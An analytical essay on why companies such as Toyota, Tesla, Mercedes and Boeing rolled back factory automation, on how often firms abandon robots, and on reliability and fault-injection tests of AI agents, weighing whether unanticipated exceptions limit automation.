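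Toyota had set up about 100 manual workspaces in its Japanese factories by 2014. According to NZ Herald, what workers learned by hammering crankshafts by hand helped Toyota shorten the production line by 96% in three years and cut material waste by about 10%. Engineers might have found some of these savings without the manual work. At Toyota's Motomachi plant, 760 robots still took part in 96% of the production process, although The Japan Times' *Gods edging out robots at Toyota facility* (2014) presented the policy as humans taking over from robots.

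### Mercedes and its options

In 2016, Mercedes-Benz announced that it was replacing some robots with people at Sindelfingen, its largest plant. The plant made more than 400,000 vehicles a year, according to Business Standard's *Mercedes boots robots from the production line*. Buyers of the S-Class, a luxury saloon, could choose carbon-fibre trim, heated and cooled cup holders and four types of cap for the tyre valves. The World Economic Forum's *This factory is replacing robots with humans* explains that Mercedes had to reprogram its robots and change its assembly patterns to keep up with this variety, and that the robots could not build the cars fast enough.

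Mercedes gave people more of the work and equipped them with smaller, more flexible robots that could operate beside them. Markus Schaefer, its head of production, said that employing more people was saving money, though he gave no figures. The company was planning to offer even more customisation, according to Fortune (2016).

Mercedes expected all of this variety, because it had designed the options and knew which ones each customer had ordered. But just 20 independent yes-or-no options allow more than a million versions of a car. Mercedes could presumably have written a program for each option, so the limit was probably economic. People could switch between options at little extra cost, whereas every change to a robot's work took engineering time.

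A few years earlier, Mercedes's parent company, Daimler, had increased automation in a different job, rear axle assembly. Krzywdzinski describes how, in about 2009, it replaced a manual process that used two robots with a process that used 45, and halved the number of assembly workers.

### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla began making the Model 3 in 2017 and tried to automate much of its battery production and final assembly. A complex network of conveyor belts moved parts around the factory, and hundreds of robotic lifters brought components to the main assembly line. Elon Musk, the chief executive, had predicted that other manufacturers would find the system very hard to copy.

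Tesla aimed to make 5,000 cars a week, but by the end of April 2018 its best week was 2,270. Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3* reported that Musk admitted excessive automation had been a mistake, and said the conveyor network hadn't worked and the company had removed it.

The most famous failure was a robot that placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. On Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Musk said that the robot had a vision system but often failed to pick up a mat, or put it in a random place, and that the line kept breaking down. Tesla tested a car with and without the mats, found no difference in cabin noise, and removed both the mats and the robot. Slate's *Elon Musk says a flufferbot caused the Model 3 delays* (2018) reports that such changes helped cut the time needed to make a battery pack from seven hours to under 17 minutes.

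The robot was failing at its normal task, not at handling exceptions, because every mat was soft and hard to grip. Tesla had also automated the step without first checking that it was necessary.

Tesla (2018) told shareholders in May that it had added "too much automation too quickly". It had introduced manual or partly automated processes on parts of the battery module line, in part of the material-moving system and at two steps of final assembly. It said that these changes were temporary and that most of its automation was very successful.

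The robotic lifters remained a problem because they were densely packed and often out of service. Tesla therefore built a second assembly line, similar to the simpler one it used for its older models (Tesla, 2018). Tesla produced 5,000 Model 3s a week around the end of June and repeated that rate several times in July.

Breakdowns can add up as errors do in a long task. As an invented example, suppose a line has 200 lifters, each works 99.5% of the time, and the line stops whenever one fails. If the failures are independent, the line runs only 37% of the time. Manual stations stop too, but a company can often add workers to catch up. Musk made this point in November 2017, when he said that Tesla could increase production of its older models by adding labour because their production was much less automated.

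The new line relied more on manual work, but Tesla said its quality and production costs were roughly equal to those of the automated line, which it expected to reach 5,000 cars a week very soon. Most of the factory stayed automated. Tesla told Bloomberg that the body line was 95% automated, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Manufacturing Revolution Starts With Model 3 Production Line* (2018). Musk later said the company's production systems as a whole were over 75% automated, according to Torque News' *Elon Musk says Tesla's production lines already over 75 percent automated*.

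### Why assembly robots may not pay

Max Warburton and Toni Sacconaghi, analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein, criticised Tesla's strategy the month before Musk's admission. They argued that machines can't deal with the inconsistencies and "things gone wrong" that people can. Quartz's *How Tesla "shot itself in the foot" by hyper-automating Model 3 production* (2018) quotes them as saying that a robot can tighten bolts consistently but won't detect a crooked thread, a bolt that doesn't quite fit or a defective seal.

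This is close to what happened at Hall 54, but it is a less certain explanation of Tesla's trouble. Tesla's plant was closed to visitors at the time, and the failures the company later described mostly involved unreliable machines. Known variety is an even weaker explanation, because Tesla had cut final assembly to fewer than 50 steps and was holding back options such as all-wheel drive until it reached 5,000 cars a week.

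Bernstein also argued that the robots would save little money even if they worked. Business Insider's *The robots are killing Tesla* gives the calculation:

- Final assembly takes about 10 hours of labour per car, at $30 an hour. Automating half of it saves $150.
- Tesla needs a skilled engineer, at $100 an hour, to program and maintain the robots. That reduces the saving to about $50.
- Tesla's plant seems to have cost $4,000 more per unit of yearly capacity than a normal one. Over seven years of production, that adds about $570 to the cost of each car.

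On these figures, Tesla would lose about $520 per car even if its automation never hit an exception. To break even, the company would have to replace workers who cost about $134 an hour.

The estimate probably overstates the loss. Tesla was also automating its battery and welding lines, so part of the extra $4,000 may be due to those lines rather than final assembly. Deepak Ahuja, Tesla's finance chief, said that at about 5,000 cars a week its depreciation would be well below $2,000 per car, and lower than most competitors'. Even so, Tesla's own figures suggest that it had little to gain from automating final assembly. Final assembly, excluding the components, made up only about 3% of the cost of a Model 3. Musk also said that the engineers who kept the mat robot running cost far more than placing the mats by hand.

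Exceptions that stop the line spread the cost of the robots over fewer cars. If Tesla had kept producing 2,270 cars a week on a line built for 5,000, Bernstein's estimate of $570 per car would have risen to about $1,260. A modest number of stoppages could therefore turn a small saving into a loss, even if each was easy to fix.

### Boeing's fuselage robots

Boeing tried to automate a much more repetitive job. Mechanics had traditionally used hand tools to install the fasteners that hold a 777 airliner's fuselage together. In 2015, the company introduced robots to do some of this work, some on the outside of the fuselage panels and others on the inside. According to Boeing's *777 Quality Information*, the robots took over about 50,000 fasteners per aircraft.

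Boeing struggled to synchronize the robots working inside and outside the 777 fuselage. The Los Angeles Times article *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* describes production snarls, more overtime and jobs that workers had to finish after the aircraft left the factory. Robotics and Automation News' *Boeing 'abandons' robots in favour of humans* cites a Seattle Times report that the robots were painful to set up and prone to error. In 2015, Boeing vice president Jason Clark blamed the early trouble on teething problems, but four years later the company was replacing the robots on the front and rear sections.

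The replacement was still partly automated. Mechanics attach flexible tracks to the fuselage, computer-controlled drills travel along the tracks to make the holes, and the mechanics insert the fasteners by hand. Boeing had already used these drills for years on the 787. It also redesigned parts of the 777's fuselage to use fasteners that were easier to install.

Boeing said that the new method was more reliable, needed less rework and took less manual work than the robots had, even though people now inserted the fasteners. Presumably, repairing the robots' mistakes had taken more labour than the robots saved. Even a low error rate could cause this. If robots installed 99.9% of 50,000 fasteners correctly, each aircraft would still have 50 to repair. Boeing planned no change in its total staffing.

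Synchronizing the robots was part of the normal procedure, so immature technology was the main cause of this rollback. Misaligned panels or other exceptions may have contributed, but neither Boeing nor the Los Angeles Times mentions any. Boeing kept using robots on the middle section of the fuselage, which suggests the technology was good enough for some of the work.

### Classifying the causes

The table gives the most likely main cause of each rollback, with Toyota's two cases listed separately.

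| Case | Most likely main cause | What the company kept or changed |
|---|---|---|
| GM, 1980s | Immature technology, made worse by haste and poor management | Kept machines for joining the body to the drivetrain and gluing in windows |
| Volkswagen's Hall 54 | Immature technology that could not cope with frequent, anticipated exceptions | Kept much of the automation but gave up its plan to go much further |
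| Toyota's assembly lines, 1990s | Cost and demand | Kept its body shops highly automated |
| Toyota's Land Cruiser welding | Possibly unanticipated exceptions | Reprogrammed the robots and brought them back |
| Mercedes, 2016 | Known variety | Gave workers smaller robots |
| Tesla, 2018 | Immature technology and cost | Removed the mats and kept most of its automation |
| Boeing, 2019 | Immature technology | Automated the drilling and changed the fasteners |

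Unanticipated exceptions were likely the main reason for removing automation in at most one of the seven cases. The cases therefore only weakly support the claim that exceptions, rather than average performance, stop automation. They more strongly support the broader claim that people are often cheaper than automation for handling variation of any kind.

However, the published explanations may leave out some exceptions. Tesla blamed the "relatively high downtime" of its lifters. That downtime could have come from one recurring fault or from hundreds of different problems that each occurred once or twice. Only the second case would support the argument. A maintenance log could show which it was, because engineers could count the kinds of stoppage that appeared exactly once, as in the Good-Turing method.

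The distinction between immature technology and exceptions also changes over time. A robot in 1983 could not handle a screw with a crooked thread, but a robot that can see the thread and choose another screw has a procedure for it. Heßler noted in 2014 that engineers had made progress on robots that detect deviations and learn from them.

Tesla and Boeing both made the work easier by changing the product. Offices often have less freedom to do this, since a company that pays invoices doesn't control how its suppliers prepare them. But many of the factory problems were physical, such as gripping a soft mat or synchronizing two robots, and an agent that works only with software doesn't face them.

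### How far to trust the case histories

The most informative comparisons are within a single company. In 1986, Volkswagen had automated 80% of its body shop but only 25% of final assembly, and Toyota and Tesla also kept highly automated body shops while cutting back elsewhere. Bad management alone is unlikely to explain why the same company succeeded in one part of the plant and struggled in another, so the work itself must matter. Welding robots join metal panels that other equipment holds in position, while final assembly involves many different parts, some of them soft or flexible. The two kinds of work differ in variety, in the dexterity they require and in how often exceptions arise, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

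The companies' own explanations call for some caution, because executives have reasons to present a reversal as a lesson learned or a temporary step. Outside analysts can also rely too heavily on famous precedents. Warburton cited Volkswagen and GM as evidence that automating final assembly doesn't work, although Volkswagen went on doing it for decades. He also said that automation was statistically associated with lower quality, but the robots may not be the cause, since companies with well-run processes may need fewer of them.

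These cases also cannot show how often automation fails. They are famous because large companies made bold promises and then changed course, which makes a good story. Fortune's article on Mercedes and the Los Angeles Times' article on Boeing both open with the words "Score one for the humans". Heßler warns that critics of automation in the 1980s treated robots' failures as a triumph for people and sometimes overrated the human role in production.

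Successful automation attracts much less attention than failed automation. Krzywdzinski found that around 2010, a leading German trade magazine stopped giving automation levels for body shops in its factory profiles because levels of 90% or more had become common.

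## How common rollback is across firms and processes

Evidence from whole industries is a better guide to how common rollback is than famous cases are. In a 2021 study in *Industrial and Corporate Change*, Krzywdzinski examined the car industry in Germany, the United States and Japan. He analysed 439 trade-press articles, 393 of them from the German monthly *Automobil Produktion*, and compared them with statistics on the number of robots in each country from 1993 to 2018.

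### Body shops and final assembly

Most European, American and Japanese body shops reached automation levels of 90% to 100% in the 1990s and stayed there. Final assembly remained far less automated. Even Nissan's showpiece plant in Kyushu reached only 20% in 1993, while Toyota's Tahara plant was at 15%. By the 2010s, Toyota was reporting less than 10%, while Volkswagen stayed near 30% at Wolfsburg.

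Jürgens, in *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, gives automation figures for each part of the plant around 1990. The Japanese averages cover only the most automated lines of nine manufacturers, so the typical Japanese line was probably less automated than the table suggests.

| | Press shop | Body shop | Paint shop | Final assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese carmakers, 1993 | 94% | 91% | 51% | 10% |
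| Volkswagen, Wolfsburg, 1991 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Average US plant, 1989 | not available | 94% | 59% | 1.5% |

The contrast within single companies therefore held across three countries with different unions and management traditions, so a few bad decisions could not explain it. It also lasted about 25 years while robots improved. Some newer robots still had trouble with variation. Krzywdzinski reports that the lightweight robots with human-like arms that came onto the market in the 2010s were slow and could work only in a very standardised environment.

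Volkswagen chose very different levels of automation for different plants even though it already had machines that could do more, so technology was not the only limit. Wolfsburg stayed near 30%, while the modernised plant of its Spanish subsidiary Seat at Martorell used hardly any automation in final assembly. Volkswagen's plants in Bratislava and Pamplona followed the same pattern as Martorell. Krzywdzinski sees the influence of Japanese and American carmakers in this choice, and lower wages may have contributed.

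Changing the car can allow more of its assembly to be automated. Electric cars have simpler drivetrains, which leaves fewer and easier assembly steps. Volkswagen began making the electric ID.3 at Zwickau in 2019 and increased assembly automation there from 12% to 30%. Zwickau is Volkswagen's model plant for electric cars, but it only matched the level of automation Wolfsburg had reached in the 1990s.

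Jürgens considers the growing number of models, versions and options a major obstacle to automation. He argues that this variety made production disruptions more frequent and slowed productivity growth. He also thinks the planners of Volkswagen's Hall 54 underestimated how quickly variety would increase. Variety can produce exceptions even when every option is known, because a plant that builds thousands of versions of a car will sometimes build a combination that nobody has tried before.

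### The downturn of the early 1990s

The downturn that exposed the fixed costs of Toyota's Tahara plant affected the whole industry, and Krzywdzinski reports that carmakers changed course in 1993 and 1994. This timing fits cost better than exceptions as the main reason for the retreat. If exceptions had been the main cause, companies would probably have retreated at different times, as each found that its own robots could not handle them.

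However, other things changed in the same years. Western carmakers were adopting lean production, a set of Japanese methods that puts the organisation of work ahead of new machinery. Toyota had tried automating assembly in the late 1980s because of a labour shortage in Japan, which the downturn presumably eased. Jürgens also reports that Toyota judged the automation at Tahara a failure and dismantled it, which suggests that the machines fell short of the company's expectations as well as costing too much.

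Some rollbacks were temporary. From the mid-1990s, carmakers removed most of the driverless vehicles from their body shops because the vehicles were expensive and often broke down. They rearranged the welding lines so that roller conveyors could move the parts instead. By the mid-2010s, driverless vehicles were back in car factories, and at Toyota's Takaoka plant they carry the cars through an assembly shop where people do nearly all the work.

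### What robot counts and automation levels leave out

The number of robots in Japan's car industry fell from a peak of 139,000 in 2008 to about 100,000 in 2018. Some of this decline may be rollback, but a company can also remove robots without giving their work to people. In the early 2000s, Toyota introduced a body line on which a single gripping tool could hold up to eight different models, so the line needed less equipment. Volkswagen bought presses that could stamp large body parts in one piece, which left fewer joints for robots to weld.

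Robots also do only some kinds of automated work. Krzywdzinski (2026) notes in *Automation and Work Through a Qualitative Lens* that most are used for welding, some assembly work in the car and electronics industries, and transport in logistics. He considers the number of robots a rather poor indicator of automation in general.

Automation levels can understate how much human work remains, because they usually give the share of production steps that machines perform and leave out supporting work such as maintenance, quality checks and the supply of parts. A body shop with a level of 95% can therefore employ far more than 5% of the people it would need without machines.

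Body shops have had very little rollback, yet they remain a long way from full autonomy. Jürgens compared jobs in Wolfsburg's body shop in 1978 with jobs in its Golf section in 2015. The share of workers doing manual work on the car itself fell from 35% to 20%. By 2015, two-thirds of the workers tended the machines. About a third of that group fed parts into them, slightly more monitored and adjusted them, and the rest did skilled work such as maintenance.

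### Spanish firms that stopped using robots

A survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year provides a direct estimate of how often companies stop using robots. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) used its data from 1990 to 2016 to follow 4,446 firms that had no robots when they joined the survey, of which 644 later adopted them. Of these, 397 (62%) kept using robots, 177 (27%) stopped, and 70 (11%) switched back and forth, so nearly 40% stopped at least once.

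*Industrial Robots and Where to Find Them*, a 2020 paper by Camilo, Gökalp and three other master's students at the Barcelona School of Economics, used the same survey to study abandonment in more detail. It reported that more than half of the firms that gave up robots did so within four years of adopting them.

Smaller firms were more likely to stop using robots. In Koch and colleagues' data, a typical firm that kept its robots had about 131 workers, while a typical firm that gave them up had 86. The relationship was fairly weak, as a firm with twice the output of another was about two percentage points less likely to stop. No other characteristic reliably predicted whether a firm would give up its robots.

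### Learning what robots cost

Camilo and colleagues attribute quick abandonment to learning. In their model, a firm divides its tasks between low-skilled workers, high-skilled workers and robots. Robots make the firm more productive, but it learns the full cost of running them only after adopting them. If the cost is too high, the firm can return to its old way of working. It can also bring the robots back later at a lower cost because it has kept some of the infrastructure.

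An invented example shows why a sensible firm might adopt robots that it will probably not keep for long. Suppose robots would save a firm $100,000 a year in wages. Running them will cost either $60,000 or $160,000 a year, with equal probability, and the firm can find out which only by trying. Installation costs another $50,000, which the firm can't recover.

If the firm had to keep the robots for five years, it would lose $100,000 on average. If it can give up after a year, it gains $200,000 over five years when the running cost is low and loses $60,000 when the cost is high. The average gain is $70,000, or $20,000 after subtracting the cost of installation. The robots are then worth trying, even though half of all firms in this position will abandon them after a year. A high rate of abandonment may partly mean that firms find robots cheap to try and easy to remove.

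The model also predicts that larger and more productive firms are more likely to adopt robots and keep them. Koch and colleagues' estimates imply that output was about 26% higher after four years of robot use among all adopters, and about 40% higher among firms that never stopped. This fits the idea that firms keep robots that work well, but the cause could run the other way, since a firm that is growing for other reasons is less likely to get rid of its machines.

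In simulations, the model reproduced the pattern of adoption and abandonment in the survey. This is only weak evidence that learning was the cause, because the students built the model to explain that pattern. The model treats running cost as a single number. Exceptions could be a large part of it, for example if the firm pays technicians to clear unexpected stoppages, but so could electricity, spare parts or routine reprogramming.

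### What the survey can't show

The survey doesn't record why firms stopped. Every four years, firms report whether they use robots in production, as one item in a list that includes computer-controlled machine tools and computer-aided design. A firm that scraps nine of its ten robots still answers yes. Small firms probably have fewer robots to scrap before their answer changes to no, and this alone could make them look more likely to give up.

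The surveys miss rollbacks in which a firm adopts and abandons robots between two survey years, such as buying a robot in 1999 and scrapping it in 2001. Firms that adopted robots shortly before the data end had little time to abandon them, so some of the 397 firms that kept their robots may have stopped using them since.

Mistaken answers have the opposite effect. Suppose that 4,000 firms without robots each answer the question three more times after joining the survey, and that 1% of their answers are a mistaken yes. A mistaken yes in either of the first two of these answers, followed by a correct no, would make a firm appear to have adopted robots and quickly given them up. There would be about 80 such cases, equal to about a third of the 247 firms that Koch and colleagues recorded as stopping at least once. Such errors could therefore explain some of the quick abandonment that the students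 attribute to learning.

Koch and colleagues found that firms invested more in machinery just before they first reported using robots. They found no such increase at 123 similar firms that never reported having robots. This makes it likely that most reported adoptions were real, but it doesn't test the answers of firms that said they had stopped using robots.

Even firms that did stop using robots may not have returned the work to people. Camilo and colleagues found that firms employed less labour and had more capital per worker after abandoning robots. If people had taken over the robots' tasks, employment would probably have risen. Firms may instead have bought other machines, closed a production line or started buying parts from a supplier. The figure of nearly 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people take work back from machines, and it doesn't measure how often exceptions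 were the reason.

A more recent study by the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) analysed data from nearly 5,000 Spanish manufacturers. UOC's *The use of robots increases productivity in SMEs* reports that robots raised productivity most in firms with fewer workers and less innovation. Both this and the earlier finding about small firms could be true. Robots may help small firms a great deal when they suit the work, and the small firms they didn't suit may already have removed them.

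### Office robots that companies withdrew

Robotic process automation is closer to the work of an AI agent than welding is. It uses software "robots" that follow fixed rules to do clerical tasks in office programs, such as copying figures from an invoice into an accounting system. For *Rolling Back to Manual Work*, Modliński, Kedziora, Jiménez Ramírez and colleagues (2022) interviewed managers and held group discussions with people who had experience of the technology. They found that companies had withdrawn some robots and given the tasks back to staff. The researchers call this re-manualization, and they knew of no earlier research on it.

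The managers' explanations fell into four groups:

- Companies had been too enthusiastic about the technology.
- People knew little about the robots or were afraid of them.
- The law or the company's supply arrangements had changed.
- The robot's code had faults.

Legal and supply changes are the closest to exceptions. A new tax rule can make a robot's procedure wrong overnight, just as a supplier's merger did for the invoice agent, and software that only follows rules will keep using the old procedure. But governments usually announce new rules in advance, so a company may decide beforehand that rewriting the robot would cost more than having a clerk do the job. The company would then be dropping the robot because of cost, not because it failed to cope with a surprise.

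The other explanations have less to do with exceptions. A company may, out of enthusiasm, automate a process that never suited robots, and fear of robots is a problem with how managers introduce them. Code faults are harder to classify, because a fault might affect every case or only a rare one the programmer overlooked.

Modliński and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and its interviews can't show how common each cause is. An AI agent that can read a new tax rule might adapt to it without a programmer, so legal changes may cause fewer rollbacks among agents than among these robots.

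### Factories that run without people

Some factories run for long periods with nobody on the production floor. Engineers call this lights-out manufacturing, because machines can work in the dark, and the Chinese examples are known as dark factories. FANUC, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has operated this way since 2001. By 2003, its robots were building about 50 new robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days.

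Xiaomi's smartphone factory in Beijing is a prominent Chinese example of a lights-out factory as of 2026. It has 11 fully automated production lines that can make 10 million phones a year. To make that many, each line would have to finish a phone about every 35 seconds, day and night. ASE, a Taiwanese company that packages and tests computer chips, has 56 lights-out factories.

"Fully automated" usually describes the production line, which still has people working around it. At a Philips factory in the Netherlands, 128 robots made electric razors while nine people checked quality at the end. In the most automated chip factories, workers monitor production and repair faulty machines. Machine shops that cut metal parts often run unattended only at night or at weekends. Staff set up the unfinished parts beforehand and remove the finished ones afterwards, and many shops keep someone nearby while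 the machines run.

Phones, chips and razors are small, and factories make them in large numbers with little variation between units. FANUC's robots are larger and made in smaller numbers, but FANUC designs both the product and the robots that build it. All these manufacturers can choose parts that are easy for machines to handle and can keep most outside variation away from the production line.

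Unattended work is also easier when a machine can stop safely and a delay does little harm, even if exceptions are just as common. If a metal-cutting machine jams at two in the morning, the shop loses a few hours of production and someone clears the jam at the start of the next shift. A delay does more harm on a moving assembly line like the one at Hall 54.

These factories are good evidence that exceptions don't always require people to be present, at least over days or weeks. They are weaker evidence for full autonomy, since people still load, inspect or repair. They also have the opposite selection problem to the famous rollbacks, because companies like to publicise factories that seem to run themselves. FANUC's 30 days is more informative than a claim of full automation because it measures how long the robots can work before they need someone. A record of why people came back would make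 it more informative still, since refilling a parts bin is very different from dealing with a fault that nobody had seen before.

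## Reliability tests of AI agents

The factory rollbacks may be a poor guide to AI agents. Industrial robots repeat a fixed program, and those in Volkswagen's Hall 54 could not reject a bad screw. An AI agent can reason about unfamiliar cases, so one that handles invoices might work out on its own why a supplier's name has changed.

Researchers can test whether reasoning is enough for an agent to handle exceptions by disturbing a task and measuring how much less often the agent succeeds. They can rephrase the instructions, break a tool or change the rules halfway through. They also need to repeat the undisturbed task, because an agent that fails half the time on ordinary work has a more basic problem than exceptions. If reasoning is enough, agents should do about as well on disturbed tasks as on normal ones.

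### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran reliability tests on agents built from 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One of the two task sets, GAIA, has 165 questions with short factual answers that an agent has to find by browsing the web, reading files or running code. People typically get more than 90% right.

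The other set, tau-bench, simulates airline customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's written policy and uses tools to change bookings or issue refunds. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

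Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then disturbed the tasks in three ways. They had an AI model rewrite the instructions with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. They changed the format of data and tools, for example from "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. They also injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into tool calls with probability 0.2.

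The group divides reliability into four dimensions, which it took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is how similar an agent's results, steps and costs are when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how well its success rate holds up when conditions change.
- Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how rarely it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how little harm follows when it does.

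Outcome consistency, the part of the first dimension that concerns results, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. Suppose two agents attempt every task five times, and each succeeds in 60% of its runs. One always succeeds at 60% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so it scores 1. The other succeeds in three of the five runs on every task, so it scores 0.2², or 0.04. The lowest realistic score is about 0.2, which is what an agent would average if every run were a coin flip, because some tasks would by chance have the same result in at least four of the five runs.

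Fault robustness is the agent's success rate with faults divided by its success rate without them, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 76% scores 0.95. The researchers calculate robustness to rephrasing and to new formats the same way.

Low consistency is weak evidence that exceptions are the problem, because random slips make results vary from run to run. An agent can mishandle an exception and still be perfectly consistent, for example by always paying a merged supplier's old account.

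### Faults, formats and phrasing

The injected faults had little effect. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, 12 of the 15 agents have a fault robustness of at least 0.95, and the lowest score is 0.81. Scores for changed formats range from 0.82 to 1. These results count against a simple version of the thesis, in which any departure from the normal procedure makes an automated system fail. A conventional program that looks for "flight_number" stops working when the field is renamed, but most agents performed almost as well after such changes.

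However, the faults were mild. In Rabanser and colleagues' pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times before passing an error to the agent. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) end in an error that reaches the agent, which can then call the tool again. At that rate, an agent that makes 20 calls has about a two-in-three chance of receiving no errors.

Rephrasing did more harm, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. One GAIA-style question about the population of France's capital became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". The agent with the best overall reliability scored 0.84, so it lost about a sixth of its successes when questions were rephrased. Several models did much worse on GAIA than on tau-bench, perhaps because reading a question slightly differently can lead an agent to run a different web search.

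Untidy messages are ordinary in customer service, so these failures are better described as trouble with expected variation than with exceptions. They suggest that weak performance on normal work is still holding agents back. The scores may also be slightly too low, because an agent could fail if a rewritten instruction had lost a detail it needed.

Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all models. Scores on Princeton's tracker range from 55% to 87%. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier draft, gave a range of 30% to 75%, but the draft's formula scored a task zero if its five runs disagreed at all. The tracker uses a corrected formula and includes newer models.

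The corrected scores are more favorable to the newest agents than the group's summary implies. The four most accurate agents, which succeed on about 75% to 80% of tasks, also have the four highest consistency scores, from 0.81 to 0.87. This is partly because an agent that nearly always succeeds has less room to vary. The least accurate agent ranks fifth in consistency because it nearly always fails, which also leaves little room to vary. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that consistency doesn't improve with capability at all.

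### Knowing which task will fail

The agents also rated their confidence after each task, from 0 to 100. Rabanser and colleagues used these ratings to measure calibration, or how closely confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

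Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. The discrimination score is the chance that an agent gave a randomly chosen success a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The agents score between 0.54 and 0.75. Discrimination has generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Even on tau-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their success rate by skipping the tasks they were least sure of, and the gain was modest.

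Discrimination matters more than calibration for catching exceptions. A company that knows its agent gets 2% of invoices wrong still has to find out which ones. But a confidence rating given after the work is finished may come too late if the agent has already sent the payment.

Recent models also broke fewer rules, according to an AI model that reviewed the records of their runs. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation on tau-bench.

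### What the study leaves out

The study used only two sets of tasks, GAIA and tau-bench. It included 26 tau-bench tasks, so each one accounts for almost four percentage points of the tau-bench score. Rabanser and colleagues tried one scaffold for each set, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. A different scaffold might handle errors much better or worse. The group also had to block several ways agents could find the GAIA answers, including online copies.

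A bigger limitation for the argument about exceptions is that the researchers chose every disturbance in advance and designed each one to leave the correct answer unchanged. Writing a flight's time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00 doesn't change the flight, whereas a supplier's merger changes what the agent should do. The study therefore shows that agents cope with much of the superficial variation that breaks ordinary software, but it hardly tests how they handle unanticipated exceptions.

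### Faults that last

Fault injection has a longer history in conventional software. In chaos engineering, which grew out of work at Netflix, engineers break parts of a running system to check that the rest keeps working. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents and combines injected faults with repeated runs and altered inputs.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They collected 57,240 discussions of software problems and proposed changes from 1,774 public projects that provide tools for agents, and used the failures described in them to decide which faults to inject and how long each should last. In the resulting mix, 91% of faults were permanent, meaning the tool kept failing until someone repaired it.

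Researchers tested two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on 25 tasks. The average task-completion score fell by 60%, from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one, though the results can't rule out a modest difference. The scaffold's error handling may have mattered more than model size.

These figures probably make agents look more fragile than they would be in everyday use. People are more likely to report a persistent fault than one that disappears after a minute, as Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge. Some tasks may also be impossible without the broken tool. Scores fell by only 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do from memory, but by 97% on a task that needed live data about games. On the second task, even an excellent agent could do little more than report the problem.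 Both models are also much weaker than the best available in late 2026.

About a fifth of the faults in the mix produced bad output without an error message. Of the faults in the mix, these are the most like the merged supplier's invoice that passes every check, because the agent gets no signal to stop.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent's average success rate can hide large differences in how it fails, so researchers often report two other measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Pass@k may suit a programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs something closer to pass^k.

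*AgentWorld* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimated chance that two attempts both succeed (pass^2) is 28/45, or 62%. The estimated chance that at least one succeeds (pass@2) is 98%.

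For eight attempts, the same record gives a pass^k of only 2%, although an agent with a true success rate of exactly 80% would succeed in all eight independent attempts about 17% of the time. The estimate is right on average but very noisy for a single task, so researchers average it over many tasks.

Newer models still show large gaps between the two measures. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight runs of each agent on auditing tasks. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and software access requests. The last column of the table shows how often an agent would succeed on every run if it had the same chance of success on every task and the runs were independent.

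| Agent | Source | Runs per task | Average success | At least once | Every time | Every time, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | *FinancialAuditBench* | 8 | 69% | 87% | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | *FinancialAuditBench* | 8 | 44% | 76% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | *FinancialAuditBench* | 8 | 28% | 44% | 18% | under 0.01% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Li and colleagues | 20 | 52% | 89% | 11% | under 0.01% |

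All four agents succeed on every attempt at far more tasks than the last column predicts, so each has some tasks it can do dependably. They differ in how they fail. Gemini 3.8 Flash never succeeds on 56% of the auditing tasks and has mixed results on 26%, while GPT-6 Astra never succeeds on 24% and has mixed results on 63%. Gemini's failures look more like a fixed set of cases it can't handle, as the argument about exceptions predicts, while most of Astra's look like slips. But a task that an agent always fails may be hard for other reasons, so Gemini's pattern doesn't prove that exceptions cause its failures.

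The gap between average success and success in every run can be fairly small on structured work. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash completed an average of 85.5% of 555 business software tasks per run, and 78.2% in all three runs. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming in a game engine, the success rate was about 31 points lower when a task had to be solved in all five runs rather than at least one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

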